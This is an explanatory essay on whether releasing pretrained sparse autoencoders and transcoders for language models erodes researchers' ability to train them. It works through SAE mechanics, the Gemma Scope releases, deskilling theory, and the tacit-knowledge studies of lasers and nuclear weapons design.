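# Whether releasing pretrained sparse autoencoders and transcoders deskills interpretability researchers

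## What sparse autoencoders and transcoders are, and what a release contains

Sparse autoencoders (SAEs) and transcoders are auxiliary neural networks that researchers train on the internals of a large language model to break its computation into parts that people can examine one at a time. They are among the main tools of mechanistic interpretability, the study of how a model gets from its input to its output. Training them in bulk is expensive, but since 2024 several AI developers and research groups have trained collections of them and put them online. Researchers can now often download one for a popular open model instead of training their own.

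Downloading these networks is convenient, but someone who only downloads them gets no practice choosing their settings, noticing that a training run is failing, or fixing the result. If nearly everyone downloads, those skills may be limited to the few groups that publish the collections. No published study seems to have measured whether this is happening. Judging it from indirect evidence requires some knowledge of what the networks compute and what a download contains.

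### Why single neurons are hard to read

A language model processes text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words. At every layer it computes a vector of numbers, called activations, for each token. In Gemma 2 2B, a small open model from Google, the vector that passes from layer to layer has 2,304 entries.

A neuron in a model is active for many unrelated features, as Google DeepMind (2024) explained when it announced its first suite of SAEs. A feature is some property of the text, such as a connection with France. Researchers therefore can't tell from a high value on one neuron which of those features is present. This is why studying neurons one by one, by seeing what text each responds to, didn't work as early interpretability researchers had hoped.

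Several lines of evidence suggest that features correspond to directions in activation space, and that only a few are present at once. If so, an activation vector is mostly a weighted sum of a few directions from a very large set. Nobody knows these directions in advance, so an SAE estimates them from data.

### How a sparse autoencoder works

An SAE has two halves. The encoder turns an activation vector x, with n entries, into a much longer list f of M numbers, nearly all of them zero. The decoder rebuilds the original vector from that list. In the notation of Lieberum, Rajamanoharan and colleagues' *Gemma Scope* (2024), the technical paper for Google DeepMind's first suite:

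$$\mathbf{f}(\mathbf{x}) = \sigma(W_{\text{enc}}\,\mathbf{x} + \mathbf{b}_{\text{enc}}), \qquad \hat{\mathbf{x}} = W_{\text{dec}}\,\mathbf{f} + \mathbf{b}_{\text{dec}}$$

Each column of the decoder matrix is a direction, and the full set of columns is the dictionary. Below, "dictionary" also means any trained SAE or transcoder. Each learned entry in the dictionary is a latent. Lieberum and colleagues prefer "latent" to "feature" because it distinguishes the directions the SAE has learned from the concepts the language model supposedly uses, which may or may not match those directions.

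The function σ makes the list sparse. In the Gemma Scope SAEs it is a JumpReLU, which leaves a number alone if it exceeds a threshold and otherwise replaces it with zero; each latent has its own learned threshold. Another common design, TopK, keeps only the K largest numbers. Training then adjusts all the weights to make the following loss small over billions of tokens:

$$\mathcal{L} = \lVert \mathbf{x} - \hat{\mathbf{x}} \rVert_2^2 + \lambda \lVert \mathbf{f} \rVert_0$$

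The first term is the reconstruction error, here the squared distance between the rebuilt vector and the original. The second term counts the active latents, and λ sets the penalty for each one. The average of that count over many tokens is L0, the usual measure of sparsity.

A small example shows the trade-off between reconstruction error and sparsity. The activation is x = (3.1, 3.9), and the dictionary contains the directions (1, 0), (0, 1) and (0.6, 0.8). With all biases at zero, the encoder takes the dot product of x with each direction, which gives 3.1, 3.9 and 4.98. If every threshold is 4, only the third latent is active, and the decoder returns 4.98 × (0.6, 0.8) = (2.988, 3.984). The squared reconstruction error is 0.112² + 0.084² = 0.0196. With a penalty of λ = 0.1 per active latent, the loss is 0.0196 + 0.1 = 0.1196.

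Thresholds of 3, 3 and 5 would instead make the first two latents active and the reconstruction perfect. But two active latents add a sparsity penalty of 0.2, so training at this λ favours the single, slightly inaccurate latent. At λ = 0.01, the two latents have the lower loss, 0.02 against 0.0296 for the single latent. Neither description of x is the correct one, so producers usually train several SAEs at the same place in the model, each with a different sparsity.

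The same trade-off applies to real dictionaries, which are much larger. One Gemma Scope SAE for layer 2 of Gemma 2 2B has 65,536 latents, according to its listing on Neuronpedia, a public website for such data, and an average of 134 of them (about 0.2%) are active on each token. The training loss doesn't refer to meaning, so the latents have no labels after training. People or other language models then label them by looking at the text on which each latent is active.

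Once a latent is labelled, a researcher can look for it in a model's faulty outputs, or steer the model by adding the latent's direction to the activations or subtracting it. The Qwen Team's *Qwen-Scope* (2026), which accompanies a suite for Alibaba's Qwen models, gives a simple example in which a model given an English prompt switched to Chinese halfway through its answer. The team ranked the latents by their activation on that answer, found a strongly active one for Chinese text, and suppressed it, which removed the stray Chinese.

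### How a transcoder differs

Each layer of a language model has an attention part, which moves information between tokens, and an MLP (multilayer perceptron), which transforms each token's vector separately. Both add their output to a running total, the residual stream. An SAE can sit at any of these places, and wherever it sits its target is its own input. A transcoder reads the vector that goes into an MLP and has to predict the vector that comes out:

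$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{TC}} = \lVert \mathbf{y}_{\text{MLP}}(\mathbf{x}) - \hat{\mathbf{y}}(\mathbf{f}(\mathbf{x})) \rVert_2^2 \; + \; \text{a sparsity penalty}$$

Suppose the MLP turns the toy vector (3.1, 3.9) into (−1, 2). An SAE on the MLP's input is trained to reconstruct (3.1, 3.9), while a transcoder is trained to predict (−1, 2) from that same input. The SAE therefore describes what is present at one point in the model, while the transcoder approximates a step of the computation. That makes transcoders useful for tracing circuits, the chains of latents through which a model arrives at an answer. As McDougall, Conmy and colleagues explain in *Gemma Scope 2* (2025), the direct connections between transcoder latents become linear once the researcher holds the attention patterns fixed, which makes their contributions easy to add up and attribute.

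Both SAEs and transcoders have larger variants. A skip transcoder adds a linear path from input to output, so the latents only need to account for what that path misses. A cross-layer transcoder takes in the MLP inputs of many layers and predicts their MLP outputs together, because one concept may span several layers and separately trained networks would each capture only part of it. A crosscoder similarly extends the ordinary SAE to the activations of several layers at once. In circuit graphs that McDougall and colleagues drew for a sample prompt on the chat version of Gemma 3 1B, cross-layer transcoders needed fewer latents than single-layer ones to account for the same share of the influence on the output.

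### What the producers publish

Lieberum and colleagues released Gemma Scope because, they wrote, research outside industry was "limited by the high cost of training a comprehensive suite of SAEs". They hoped it would make more ambitious safety work easier for the community. A suite is a collection of dictionaries for one model family, covering many layers, dictionary sizes and sparsity levels. Gemma Scope has more than 400 SAEs in its main release, and over 2,000 counting sparsity variants separately. Its successor followed in December 2025. Google DeepMind's announcement, *Gemma Scope 2* (2025), describes it as the largest open release of interpretability tools by an AI lab, to the team's knowledge.

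| | Gemma Scope (2024) | Gemma Scope 2 (December 2025) |
|---|---|---|
| Language models | Gemma 2 2B and 9B on all layers; 27B on three layers | Gemma 3 270M, 1B, 4B, 12B and 27B on all layers |
| Places with SAEs | Attention output, MLP output, residual stream (27B: residual stream only) | Attention output, MLP output, residual stream |
| Latents per SAE | About 16,000 to 1 million | About 16,000 to 1 million |
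| Transcoders | One suite, for 2B | Every layer of every model, with and without the skip path |
| Multi-layer networks | None | Crosscoders on four layers per model; cross-layer transcoders for 270M and 1B |
| Chat-tuned models | 9B, on three layers | All five sizes |

Other groups have also published suites. Llama Scope (2024) covers Meta's Llama 3.1 8B. Qwen-Scope has 14 groups of SAEs for seven Qwen3 and Qwen3.5 models. They cover every layer, but only the residual stream.

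A release gives users the weights, under a licence that permits free reuse in the case of both Gemma suites. In Gemma Scope 2, each set of weights comes with a small configuration file containing the exact L0. The model card, a page of instructions on the hosting site Hugging Face, has advice on which dictionary to pick. In the *Gemma Scope 2* card for the 4B chat model, Google recommends a residual-stream SAE with 64,000 or 256,000 latents and an L0 between 30 and 60 for most tasks. The card is evidently a template, since its description of the 4B model's residual-stream folder refers to the 270M base model. A user who wants to be certain what a file contains therefore can't rely on the card alone.

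The producers also publish evaluation scores. One is the SAE's reconstruction error relative to the error from always guessing the average activation. The other measures how much worse the model predicts the next token when the SAE's reconstruction replaces its real activations. Lieberum and colleagues warn that the field has no agreed measure of a good SAE, and McDougall and colleagues repeated the warning a year later. Poor results can also be useful. For example, someone planning to study translation would want to know that the Gemma Scope SAEs did worst on Europarl, a multilingual collection of parliamentary text, perhaps because their training text was mostly English.

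The transcoders in the first Gemma Scope came with a larger caveat. At equal L0, they damaged the model's predictions more than SAEs on the MLP output did. Earlier researchers had found the reverse on GPT-2 Small, a much smaller model. Lieberum and colleagues suggested that transcoders might scale badly, that JumpReLU might suit SAEs better, that other details of training might favour SAEs, or that there might be an implementation error in their own transcoders or in the earlier SAEs. They published the weights without resolving the question. The caveat is in an appendix, and a user can't tell from the scores alone whether they reflect a limit of the method or a mistake in one implementation.

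Both technical papers end with a list of problems for users to work on, but only the 2024 list has a heading for improving SAEs themselves. Under it are questions about circular features, features that several layers produce jointly, and compressing the weights. In the 2025 paper, McDougall and colleagues write that they are keen on circuit analysis and on practical uses such as debugging strange model behaviour, and less excited about basic research into new SAE designs.

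### Dashboards and loading code

Many users will first see a dictionary in a web browser. Neuronpedia's *Introduction* describes the site as a public database with free tools that require no setup and no GPU (the type of chip that normally runs these models). The site has pages for more than 64 million latents from Gemma Scope 2. A typical page, or dashboard, shows the passages on which the latent is most active, the tokens it makes more or less likely, and how often it is active. It also has a box where users can try their own text.

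One latent from Gemma Scope 2, for instance, has the label "documentation links and related topics". It is active on 0.006% of tokens. Neuronpedia lists "Introduction", "Concepts" and "Installation" among the tokens it promotes, and "official" and "documentation" among those it suppresses. For many latents, the label is a guess written by a language model after reading the passages that activate the latent most. Visitors can vote on the explanation or add their own. A dashboard like this makes it quick to form a view of a single latent. It is less useful for judging the quality of the whole dictionary, which depends on things like reconstruction error that a page about one latent doesn't cover.

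Researchers who want to work in code can use SAELens, an open-source Python library from the same organisation as Neuronpedia. Its `SAE.from_pretrained` function fetches a dictionary, given the name of a release (say, the residual-stream SAEs for Gemma 2 2B) and the name of a dictionary within it (say, the SAE for layer 12 with about 16,000 latents). `sae.encode` then turns activations into latents, and `sae.decode` turns latents back into activations. The user still has to run the language model to get the activations.

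A released SAE is ready to use partly because its producers have simplified it. During training, Lieberum and colleagues divided all activations by a constant C, since activations at different places in a model can differ in size by orders of magnitude, and subtracted the decoder's bias before encoding. A user who forgot either step would get nonsense, so after training they folded both steps into the weights, multiplying each threshold by C and adjusting the biases to match. The finished SAE accepts raw activations. SAELens does something similar with BatchTopK SAEs, which fix the average number of active latents across a batch during training. It saves them as JumpReLU SAEs so that they work on a batch of any size. These changes are sensible, but they also mean that a user can work with an SAE for months without learning that activations were normalised during training, or that the SAE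 was trained with a different design from the one on its label.

Training a dictionary with the same library involves choices and monitoring that loading one does not. The sample run in SAELens' *Training Sparse Autoencoders* is for a tiny one-layer model, and its configuration has 28 values, including the dataset, the number of latents, the sparsity coefficient, the learning rate and the schedules on which the last two change. During the run, the user watches L0, the reconstruction error and the number of dead latents (those that almost never activate) to see whether training is going well.

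The gap is narrower than 28 settings might suggest. The library's developers say that training a decent SAE for a real language model usually takes a matter of hours on a single A100 data-centre GPU, and they encourage beginners to copy settings from the configuration files of SAEs that others have trained with SAELens and uploaded. But that estimate is for one SAE at one place in one model, and a researcher who wants to trace circuits needs dictionaries on every layer.

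## What deskilling would mean here, and the argument for it

Deskilling is a change in who is able to do what. A researcher who needs dictionaries on every layer has a good reason to download a pretrained suite, and that decision alone isn't deskilling. The term comes from the study of factory and office work, where people have argued about it for fifty years, and it covers several changes that can happen separately.

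### Braverman and his critics

The American writer Harry Braverman made the idea famous in *Labor and Monopoly Capital* (1974). He argued that managers separate the planning of work from its execution, keep the planning for themselves, build as much knowledge as they can into machines and procedures, and leave workers with simpler tasks. The workers are then cheaper and easier to control, because the employer no longer depends on what only they know. *Continuity and Change in Labor Process Analysis*, a review of the forty years of debate since the book, summarizes his view that twentieth-century work looked safer, cleaner and more automated while it was actually becoming less skilled, more controlled and more intensive.

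The main objection is that technology also creates skills. An employer may profit more from retraining workers and giving them autonomy than from simplifying their jobs. Economic historians who study the eighteenth and nineteenth centuries find that some skills were lost, some gained and some displaced, with no clear overall tendency toward deskilling. Braverman may not have disagreed. According to Jacobin's *A Half-Century of Harry Braverman’s Labor and Monopoly Capital* (2025), many readers have reduced the book to the claim that capitalism pushes workers into ever simpler jobs, but Braverman insisted that this claim was too simple.

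Only part of this applies to interpretability. A PhD student who downloads Gemma Scope has no manager trying to cut her wages, and she still plans her own research. But knowledge can move from people into a tool, as it does when producers fold normalisation into an SAE's weights. The objection applies too, since the student could use the weeks she would have spent on training runs to learn how to test what a latent does.

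### Five changes that share a name

A complaint that researchers are being deskilled could refer to any of the changes in this table.

| Change | What happens | What would show it |
|---|---|---|
| Decay | A person who could train dictionaries gets worse at it | The same person does worse on the same training task after some years of only downloading |
| Non-acquisition | Newcomers never learn to train them | Recent entrants have less training experience than earlier entrants had at the same career stage |
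| Dilution | More people can train them, but they are a smaller share of the field | Counts of trainers and of all researchers at two dates |
| Shrinkage | Fewer people can train them | A count of trainers that falls between two dates |
| Shift | People get better at something else, such as evaluation | Researchers who download do worse at training but better at evaluation than earlier researchers did |

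These can occur together. If newcomers never learn to train sparse autoencoders and transcoders, and the people who know how move on to other work, non-acquisition leads to shrinkage even though no one's skill has decayed. A shift can accompany any of the others and may make them harmless.

Most of these observations are hard to get, because papers record what researchers did and give little evidence of what else they could have done. In a count of papers that use downloaded dictionaries, someone who trained a hundred SAEs in 2024 and downloads one in 2026 looks the same as someone who has never trained any. The count therefore measures practice, which is only indirect evidence of skill.

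Below, "deskilling" means dilution or shrinkage that a tool has caused by making the skill unnecessary for daily work. It could happen through decay or non-acquisition. Three cases show why the definition requires the tool to be the cause.

A student who has loaded dozens of SAEs but never trained one is a case of non-acquisition rather than decay, because she never had the skill to lose. Whether the releases are responsible depends on what she would have done without them. If she would have trained a small SAE herself, the field has one fewer person who can train SAEs because of the releases. If she would have chosen a different subject, the field has gained a researcher and has just as many people who can train SAEs as it would have had otherwise.

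Suppose, with invented numbers, that a field grows from 100 researchers, 50 of whom can train a dictionary, to 1,000 researchers, 80 of whom can. The number of trainers has risen by 60%, but their share has fallen from 50% to 8%. Whether the number or the share matters depends on what the field needs trainers for. For inventing better training methods, 80 trainers are probably better than 50. For catching faults in everyday projects, trainers have to be spread across many teams. If researchers formed teams of four at random, about 94% of teams in the small field would include a trainer, compared with about 28% in the large one.

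Even so, neither number shows that the releases caused anything. Without them, the field might have grown to only 200 researchers, 90 of them trainers. In that case, the releases reduced the number of trainers by ten, even though the count went up. Or the field might have stalled at 110 researchers and 55 trainers, in which case the releases helped to produce 25 more trainers.

In the last case, the main engineer of a team that publishes suites takes a job elsewhere. This isn't deskilling, because she still has her skill and no tool has made it unnecessary, although her old team may struggle with its next suite. The effect on the rest of the field depends on how many other teams can do the same work. If there are fifty such teams, her departure is a problem only for her old team, but if there are three, it could delay the dictionaries that everyone else was planning to download.

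### Skills that are hard to write down

How worrying this is depends on how people learn to train dictionaries. If papers, code and configuration files contain everything they need, a field that had lost the skill could relearn it by reading. But sociologists of science have studied skills that can't be learned by reading alone. These skills involve tacit knowledge, which people gain through practice and have not written down or cannot fully write down. Collins (2001) credits the physical chemist Michael Polanyi with introducing the idea that scientists have such knowledge.

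The best-known study of it, *The TEA Set* (Collins, 1974), looked at the TEA laser, a gas laser that works at atmospheric pressure and that a Canadian defence laboratory had announced in 1970. In the summer of 1971 Collins found seven British laboratories that had built one or were trying to. The equipment cost between £500 and £2,000, and someone who had built the simpler version before could build another in a few days. Despite a considerable literature on the laser, nobody Collins spoke to had built a working one from written sources alone, although several had tried. The laboratories that succeeded had learned through visits, telephone calls or staff who came from a laboratory with a working laser.

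Some of what the documents left out was mundane. In Physics Today's *Q&A*, Collins gives the example of the lead from a large capacitor to the laser's top electrode. If the lead is too long, its inductance (its opposition to changes in current) is too high and the laser doesn't work. Someone with only a circuit diagram would naturally put the heavy capacitor on the bench and end up with a long lead, while someone who had visited another laboratory would build a metal frame to hold the capacitor close to the electrode.

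The experts didn't always know what mattered either. One laboratory was given equations for the shape of the electrodes and the impression that they had to be machined very precisely, which it found too difficult. Another British laboratory filed its electrodes roughly from templates and an American one used lengths of aluminium banister rail, and both lasers worked.

Collins found that every laboratory that passed on the skill had built a working laser itself. Two of his respondents described failed attempts to learn from someone who "had all the particulars" but had never built one. If training a dictionary is similar, a community of users can't preserve the skill just by reading and talking about it. But the engineer who leaves her team might spread her skill, since four of the twelve transfers that Collins traced involved someone moving between laboratories for a time.

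Collins says much less about what happens when people can get the device ready-made. Three of the seven laboratories mainly wanted the laser's beam for other experiments, roughly as a researcher might want a dictionary to study something else. But commercial models were only just becoming available, and one British laboratory had bought one after failing to build its own.

Some of the failures also had a simpler cause, which was that competing laboratories withheld information. Scientists admitted that they answered visitors' questions truthfully but volunteered nothing, and a member of the Canadian laboratory said that a published article never contains enough for someone else to repeat the work. Knowledge that people withhold is different from knowledge they can't express. A group that publishes its code and settings withholds much less. Collins thought the laser was probably an unusually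 good illustration of his argument, because the field was new and the work experimental.

### Whether a field can lose a skill it already has

While Collins studied how a skill spreads, MacKenzie and Spinardi (1995) asked in *Tacit Knowledge, Weapons Design, and the Uninvention of Nuclear Weapons* whether one could disappear. They argued that if people stopped designing nuclear weapons, and no new generation learned from the existing designers, the world would have uninvented the weapons "in an important (though qualified) sense". People could build them again, but doing so would be more like reinventing them than copying them.

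The reasoning appears in the version MacKenzie reprinted in *Knowing Machines* (1996). Explicit knowledge survives anything short of social catastrophe once enough people have stored copies of it. Tacit knowledge lasts only as long as people practise it and teach it to others. If it dies out, the next generation has no complete instructions to follow, so relearning the skill may take as long as learning it did originally.

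Part of the evidence comes from interviews by the sociologists MacKenzie and Spinardi with nearly fifty current and retired members of weapons laboratories. Much of the designers' work was with software, which makes their case closer to interpretability than it may seem. They predicted explosions with programs of 100,000 to a million lines, but said it took experience to know which parts of a program to trust. One estimated that a new designer needed five years to become useful. Another had tried to put all of this into a classified textbook but couldn't, because the subject was "too dynamic". *Isn't it time we forgot about the atomic bomb?*, the sociologists' newspaper summary of their research, put the number of fully experienced American designers at no more than a few dozen, and shrinking fast.

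Their other main evidence is the history of weapons programmes. The physicist Klaus Fuchs gave the Soviet Union a detailed diagram and description of the first American bomb, but Soviet scientists still took four years to build a copy, slightly longer than the original project took.

None of this is conclusive, as MacKenzie and Spinardi acknowledge. Weapons designers were campaigning against a ban on nuclear testing at the time, which gave them a reason to stress how much their judgement depended on tests. The Soviet team had to create an entire industry to produce plutonium, so tacit knowledge alone doesn't explain the four years. And the loss of skill is only a prediction about what might follow a break of perhaps two generations. SAEs for language models have existed for only a few years, and most of the people who trained the early ones are presumably still working.

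### How much of this applies to software

MacKenzie and Spinardi point out that copying a computer program is much easier than writing it, whereas each new person has to build up tacit knowledge again. People can copy a released dictionary and the code that trained it. If everyone who had worked on Gemma Scope retired tomorrow, the files would still load, but they don't contain the judgement that went into choosing the settings or rejecting a bad run.

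Still, researchers seem to get further with written instructions for SAEs than they did with those for the laser. *FaithfulSAE* (2025) trained its own SAEs for several small models on an RTX 3090 Ti, a gaming graphics card, taking learning rates and sparsity levels roughly from scaling laws that Gao and colleagues had published in 2024. *Sparse Autoencoder Attribution Graphs Are Decided at the Margin* (2026) uses public SAEs and also its own training program, written from a recipe by Gao and colleagues. No laboratory in Collins's study managed the equivalent with the laser. The contrast is probably less sharp than it looks, because papers rarely record how many runs failed first or whom the researchers asked for help. But it suggests that the laser is a poor guide to how hard it is to train a basic SAE.

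Practice is quicker too. A weapons designer might wait a long time for a test, while someone training a single SAE may have a result within hours, so a person whose skill had decayed could practise over a weekend. Related skills would also help. MacKenzie and Spinardi concede that a weapons programme can draw on experience from civilian nuclear power, and a machine-learning engineer who has never trained an SAE has probably seen many other networks train successfully or fail.

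People can attempt to train an SAE far more easily than they could attempt to build a laser, but they may find it harder to tell whether they have succeeded. Collins could tell whether a laboratory had learned to build the laser, because a working laser produces a beam. Failure was also obvious when the American weapons laboratory at Livermore tested its first bomb in 1953, because the tower holding the bomb was left standing. A badly trained SAE still loads and produces latents, and there is no agreed measure of quality that would expose it.

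### The argument in four premises

No one in the research literature seems to have put forward a full argument that releasing dictionaries deskills interpretability researchers, or to have argued against one. The version here is assembled from the ideas above and from remarks that researchers have made for other purposes:

1. People learn to train dictionaries mainly by training them.
2. Releases stop people from training who otherwise would have, so the know-how gathers in a few groups.
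3. People without that know-how can't find or repair faults in the dictionaries they use.
4. The resulting loss outweighs the time that releases save.

If all four claims are true, the field would have been better off with fewer releases or different kinds of releases. The first two would establish that deskilling is happening, and the other two would make it a problem. Someone could therefore accept that deskilling is happening and still think it is as harmless as most biologists being unable to build a microscope.

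Of the argument's premises, the laser and weapons studies most directly support the one that people learn mainly by training. But researchers have trained SAEs from published recipes, which counts against a strong form of it. If documentation can teach someone to produce an ordinary SAE but not to rescue a failing run or design a better method, the premise is true only of the harder skills, which may be the ones that matter most.

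*CE-Bench* (2025), a benchmark for how interpretable SAEs are, bears on the claim that releases stop people from training. It used 93 pretrained SAEs instead of training new ones, partly to save computation and partly because standard public SAEs made comparison with an earlier benchmark fairer. But it isn't clear that the releases reduced the number of researchers who train SAEs. Without them, the team might have trained a few SAEs or might never have built the benchmark. SAEs of its own would also have been worse for the comparison it wanted.

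*Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful for Java Function Bug Detection?* (2025) comes closer to describing dependence, because it lists the need for a trained SAE as a limitation of its method. According to the paper, training a good SAE is "non-trivial" and often takes substantial computing resources, and public SAEs reduce that need only for commonly studied models. Anyone working on a new or proprietary model still has to train one. But the obstacle described here is computing power, as it was for Lieberum and colleagues. If computing power holds most people back, withholding releases would lead to less research and hardly any more people training SAEs. The second premise requires people who had the resources to train SAEs and would have done so, but didn't because they could download them.

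The claim about faults combines two abilities, finding a fault and fixing it. A user might find a fault by comparing an SAE's output with the model's behaviour but not know how to fix it. Training experience doesn't guarantee a diagnosis, since Google DeepMind's team couldn't explain the weak scores of its first transcoders. A more defensible premise is that people who have trained dictionaries notice certain faults sooner, or can repair faults that others can only report. Its importance depends on how common those faults are and whether users can ask the producer for help.

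Even if the other three premises hold, the harm from missing expertise may or may not outweigh the time saved. Many projects save time, and each saving is easy to estimate because a researcher knows roughly how long training would have taken. The harm is harder to estimate. It may usually be close to zero, but an unnoticed fault in a popular suite could affect every project that uses it.

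## What training a dictionary requires, and how much of it is written down

Someone who wants to learn to train dictionaries has plenty to read. Lieberum and colleagues published most of their settings for Gemma Scope, SAELens has a long training guide, and several researchers have posted advice online. Whether this can replace practice depends on what can go wrong during a training run and whether someone who has only read about training would notice.

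### Collecting the activations

To train a dictionary, a researcher first runs the language model on billions of tokens and records its activations at one place in the model. The smallest Gemma Scope SAEs, with about 16,000 latents, were trained on 4 billion tokens each, and the largest, with about a million latents, on 16 billion.

These recordings take up far more space than the text. A token of text needs a few bytes, but its activation vector in Gemma 2 2B has 2,304 entries of four bytes each, or about 9 kilobytes. Activations for 8 billion tokens, recorded at one place in the larger 9B model, filled about 100 tebibytes of disk. Lieberum and colleagues stored them anyway because they wanted to be able to retrain SAEs whenever they changed a setting, and they estimated that keeping the data for 10 to 100 days usually costs at least ten times less than running the language model over the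 text again. Someone who already knew the right settings might do better to generate the activations as needed. Whether to store them therefore depends partly on how many runs the trainer expects to discard, which is hard to guess the first time.

Some tokens are special markers that show where a document begins and ends, or padding that fills short sequences up to a fixed length. Lieberum and colleagues left all of these out. For chat-tuned models they also left out the fixed markers before the user's message, which have much larger activations than other tokens and are the same in every document. Since training squares the error, a vector ten times larger than usual can add 100 times as much to the loss, and the SAE may use latents on tokens that carry no information. This doesn't show up in the average error, so a trainer has to break the error down by position in the text. Padding is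 easy for a language model to predict, so an evaluation score that includes it looks better than it should.

The trainer then shuffles the activations, because neighbouring tokens come from the same document and an unshuffled batch would cover only a few topics. Lieberum and colleagues shuffled in groups of about a million. They guessed that a perfect shuffle wouldn't help much, but hadn't checked systematically. In one early experiment on a one-layer model, three SAEs trained without any shuffling came out slightly better than the best shuffled ones. The researcher was surprised and didn't recommend giving up shuffling, which Anthropic considered important. A newcomer can copy the standard practice, but nobody seems sure how much shuffling matters.

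### Scaling the activations

Activations in one layer can be many times larger than in another, and this changes the effect of the sparsity penalty. In the earlier example, with x = (3.1, 3.9) and λ = 0.1, training favoured one latent with a squared error of 0.0196 over two latents with no error.

Suppose another layer has the same activations multiplied by ten, so x is (31, 39). The single latent's error is ten times larger in each entry, so the squared error is 100 times larger, or 1.96. The penalty doesn't change, because it only counts active latents. Using one latent now gives a loss of 2.06, while using two still gives 0.2, so training favours two. Relative to the error, the same λ is 100 times weaker, and the trainer would have to raise it to 10 to restore the original balance.

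Joseph Bloom ran into a version of this problem in early 2024, when he published 12 SAEs for GPT-2 Small while in MATS, a training programme for AI safety researchers. He used an older penalty, L1, which adds up the sizes of the active latents instead of counting them. When activations grow tenfold, so does this penalty, but the squared error still grows a hundredfold. GPT-2's activations get larger from layer to layer and Bloom used the same penalty coefficient throughout, so his training pushed less hard for sparsity in later layers. L0 rose from 12 in his first SAE to 71 in his tenth. The trend was visible in his results, but another researcher, Georg Lang, pointed out the likely cause.

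Dividing the activations by a constant prevents this, but trainers use different constants. Lieberum and colleagues scaled activations so that the average squared length of a vector was 1. Stevens, in *Training SAEs*, a set of practical notes last updated in November 2025, recommends an average length of √d, where d is the number of entries, as Anthropic does. For Gemma 2 2B, √d is 48, which makes squared errors about 2,304 times larger than under the Gemma Scope convention. A λ copied from one program into the other would be wrong by the same factor. The sources describe both conventions, but someone who overlooked the difference and copied λ from Gemma Scope into a program that uses √d would get an SAE with far too many active latents.

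### Choosing starting values, width and sparsity

Lieberum and colleagues initialized the SAE's decoder with random directions of length 1 and copied its transpose into the encoder, so that each latent at first responded to the same direction it wrote. Training then changed the two matrices independently. Gao and colleagues at OpenAI had recommended this initialization because it leaves fewer dead latents.

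Initializing the encoder as the transpose of the decoder makes less sense for a transcoder, which reads one kind of vector and writes another, and Lieberum and colleagues dropped the step for theirs. But the input and output vectors have the same length, so a program that used the transpose by mistake would run without an error message. Someone training a transcoder therefore has to know the reason for the rule as well as the rule itself.

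Anthropic instead mixes random weights with activation vectors from the training data. According to Stevens, it recommends 80% data for SAEs but 40% for one kind of crosscoder. He concludes that no proportion is right for every case.

The trainer also chooses the width, meaning the number of latents. Wider SAEs reconstruct activations better at the same L0, but a latent for a broad concept in a narrow SAE often splits into several more specific latents in a wider one. Lieberum and colleagues thought it was unclear whether this splitting makes wide SAEs more or less useful in practice.

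Choosing sparsity used to take trial and error, because the trainer can't predict L0 from λ. In one set of Gemma Scope SAEs, λ = 6 × 10⁻⁴ produced an L0 of about 50, but the only way to find this out was to train them. TopK designs avoid this search because the trainer sets K directly. The trainer still has to decide what K should be, and there is evidence that both very low and very high values harm an SAE.

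### Teaching the thresholds

In a JumpReLU SAE, each latent has a threshold that training must adjust. Training normally calculates how a tiny change in each parameter would affect the loss, then moves the parameter in the direction that lowers it. This fails for thresholds because a tiny change in a threshold almost always leaves the same latents active on the same tokens, so the sparsity penalty doesn't change.

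Lieberum and colleagues therefore replaced the true derivative with an estimate. In a simple form of it, let z be the number that the encoder computes for a latent, θ its threshold, and H a function that is 1 when z is above the threshold and 0 otherwise:

$$\frac{\partial}{\partial \theta} H(z-\theta) \approx \begin{cases} -1/\varepsilon & \text{if } |z-\theta| < \varepsilon/2 \\ 0 & \text{otherwise} \end{cases}$$

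Only tokens on which z is close to the threshold count. The bandwidth ε determines how close they have to be.

As an invented example, suppose z is spread evenly over a range of 0.2 around the threshold. Raising the threshold by 0.01 would switch the latent off on 5% of tokens, so the correct derivative of the fraction of tokens on which it fires is −5. With Gemma Scope's batch of 4,096 tokens and bandwidth of 0.001, about 20 tokens fall close enough to the threshold to contribute to the estimate. Each contributes −1,000, so the average over the batch is about −5, which matches the correct derivative.

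At a bandwidth of 0.00001, about four batches in five would contain no token within the band around the threshold and give an estimate of zero, while a batch with one would give −24. The estimates are right on average but extremely noisy. At a bandwidth of 0.1, half the batch would fall within the band, so the estimates would have little noise. But real values of z aren't spread evenly, and a wide band includes many tokens far from the threshold, which provide little information about what happens near it.

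Lieberum and colleagues found that when the bandwidth was too large, the SAEs were sparse but reconstructed the activations less well than they could have. When it was too small, the thresholds failed to train at all and the SAEs weren't sparse. After trying different values at several layers and sites, they settled on 0.001, given how they scaled the activations.

The SAELens guide turns this into advice a beginner can use. It recommends increasing the bandwidth, and perhaps the initial threshold, if L0 hasn't fallen by the end of training. It also warns that this design works best with at least 2 billion tokens, so a beginner might mistake a short run for a badly configured one. Its sample bandwidth is 0.01 for DeepMind's penalty and 2.0 for a variant from Anthropic. These numbers are safe to copy only along with the penalty and scaling that go with them.

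### Dead and overactive latents

A dead latent usually gets no signal from the reconstruction error, so it can't recover by itself. Latents can die if the learning rate is too high, or if the sparsity penalty is too strong before they have learned anything useful. A trainer has to count dead latents separately, because the reconstruction error doesn't reliably reveal them. One early SAE from Google DeepMind recovered about 97.5% of the language model's performance, on a scale where 0% means deleting the activations, although most of its 131,072 latents were dead.

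The usual precaution is to raise the penalty gradually. Gemma Scope raised λ from zero to its full value over the first 10,000 steps, about 1% of a run on 4 billion tokens. SAELens' sample run takes 5% of training to reach the full penalty, and Anthropic recommends increasing the penalty throughout training for its own design. These recipes use different penalties, so they don't directly contradict one another, but together they don't give a newcomer a general rule.

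Fixes for dead latents are harder to copy than precautions against them. Anthropic first used resampling, which periodically gives dead latents new weights. Anthropic later proposed ghost gradients, an extra term in the loss that sends dead latents a training signal. Google DeepMind tried to replicate ghost gradients in 2024 and found that they worked less well than resampling. Multiplying the extra term by the proportion of latents that were dead made ghost gradients competitive, but the team saw no strong reason to switch. It also tried some of Anthropic's other suggestions and adopted only one, a change to a setting of Adam, the standard optimiser. Even with Anthropic's instructions, an experienced team had to run its own experiments to find out what worked for it.

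Some latents activate too often, on more than 10% of tokens. Plotting how often each latent activates makes them easy to find, but people often can't say what they represent. The first Gemma Scope SAEs contained a small cluster of them. For Gemma Scope 2, Google DeepMind added a penalty on frequently active latents and found that an aggressive version removed every latent above 10%.

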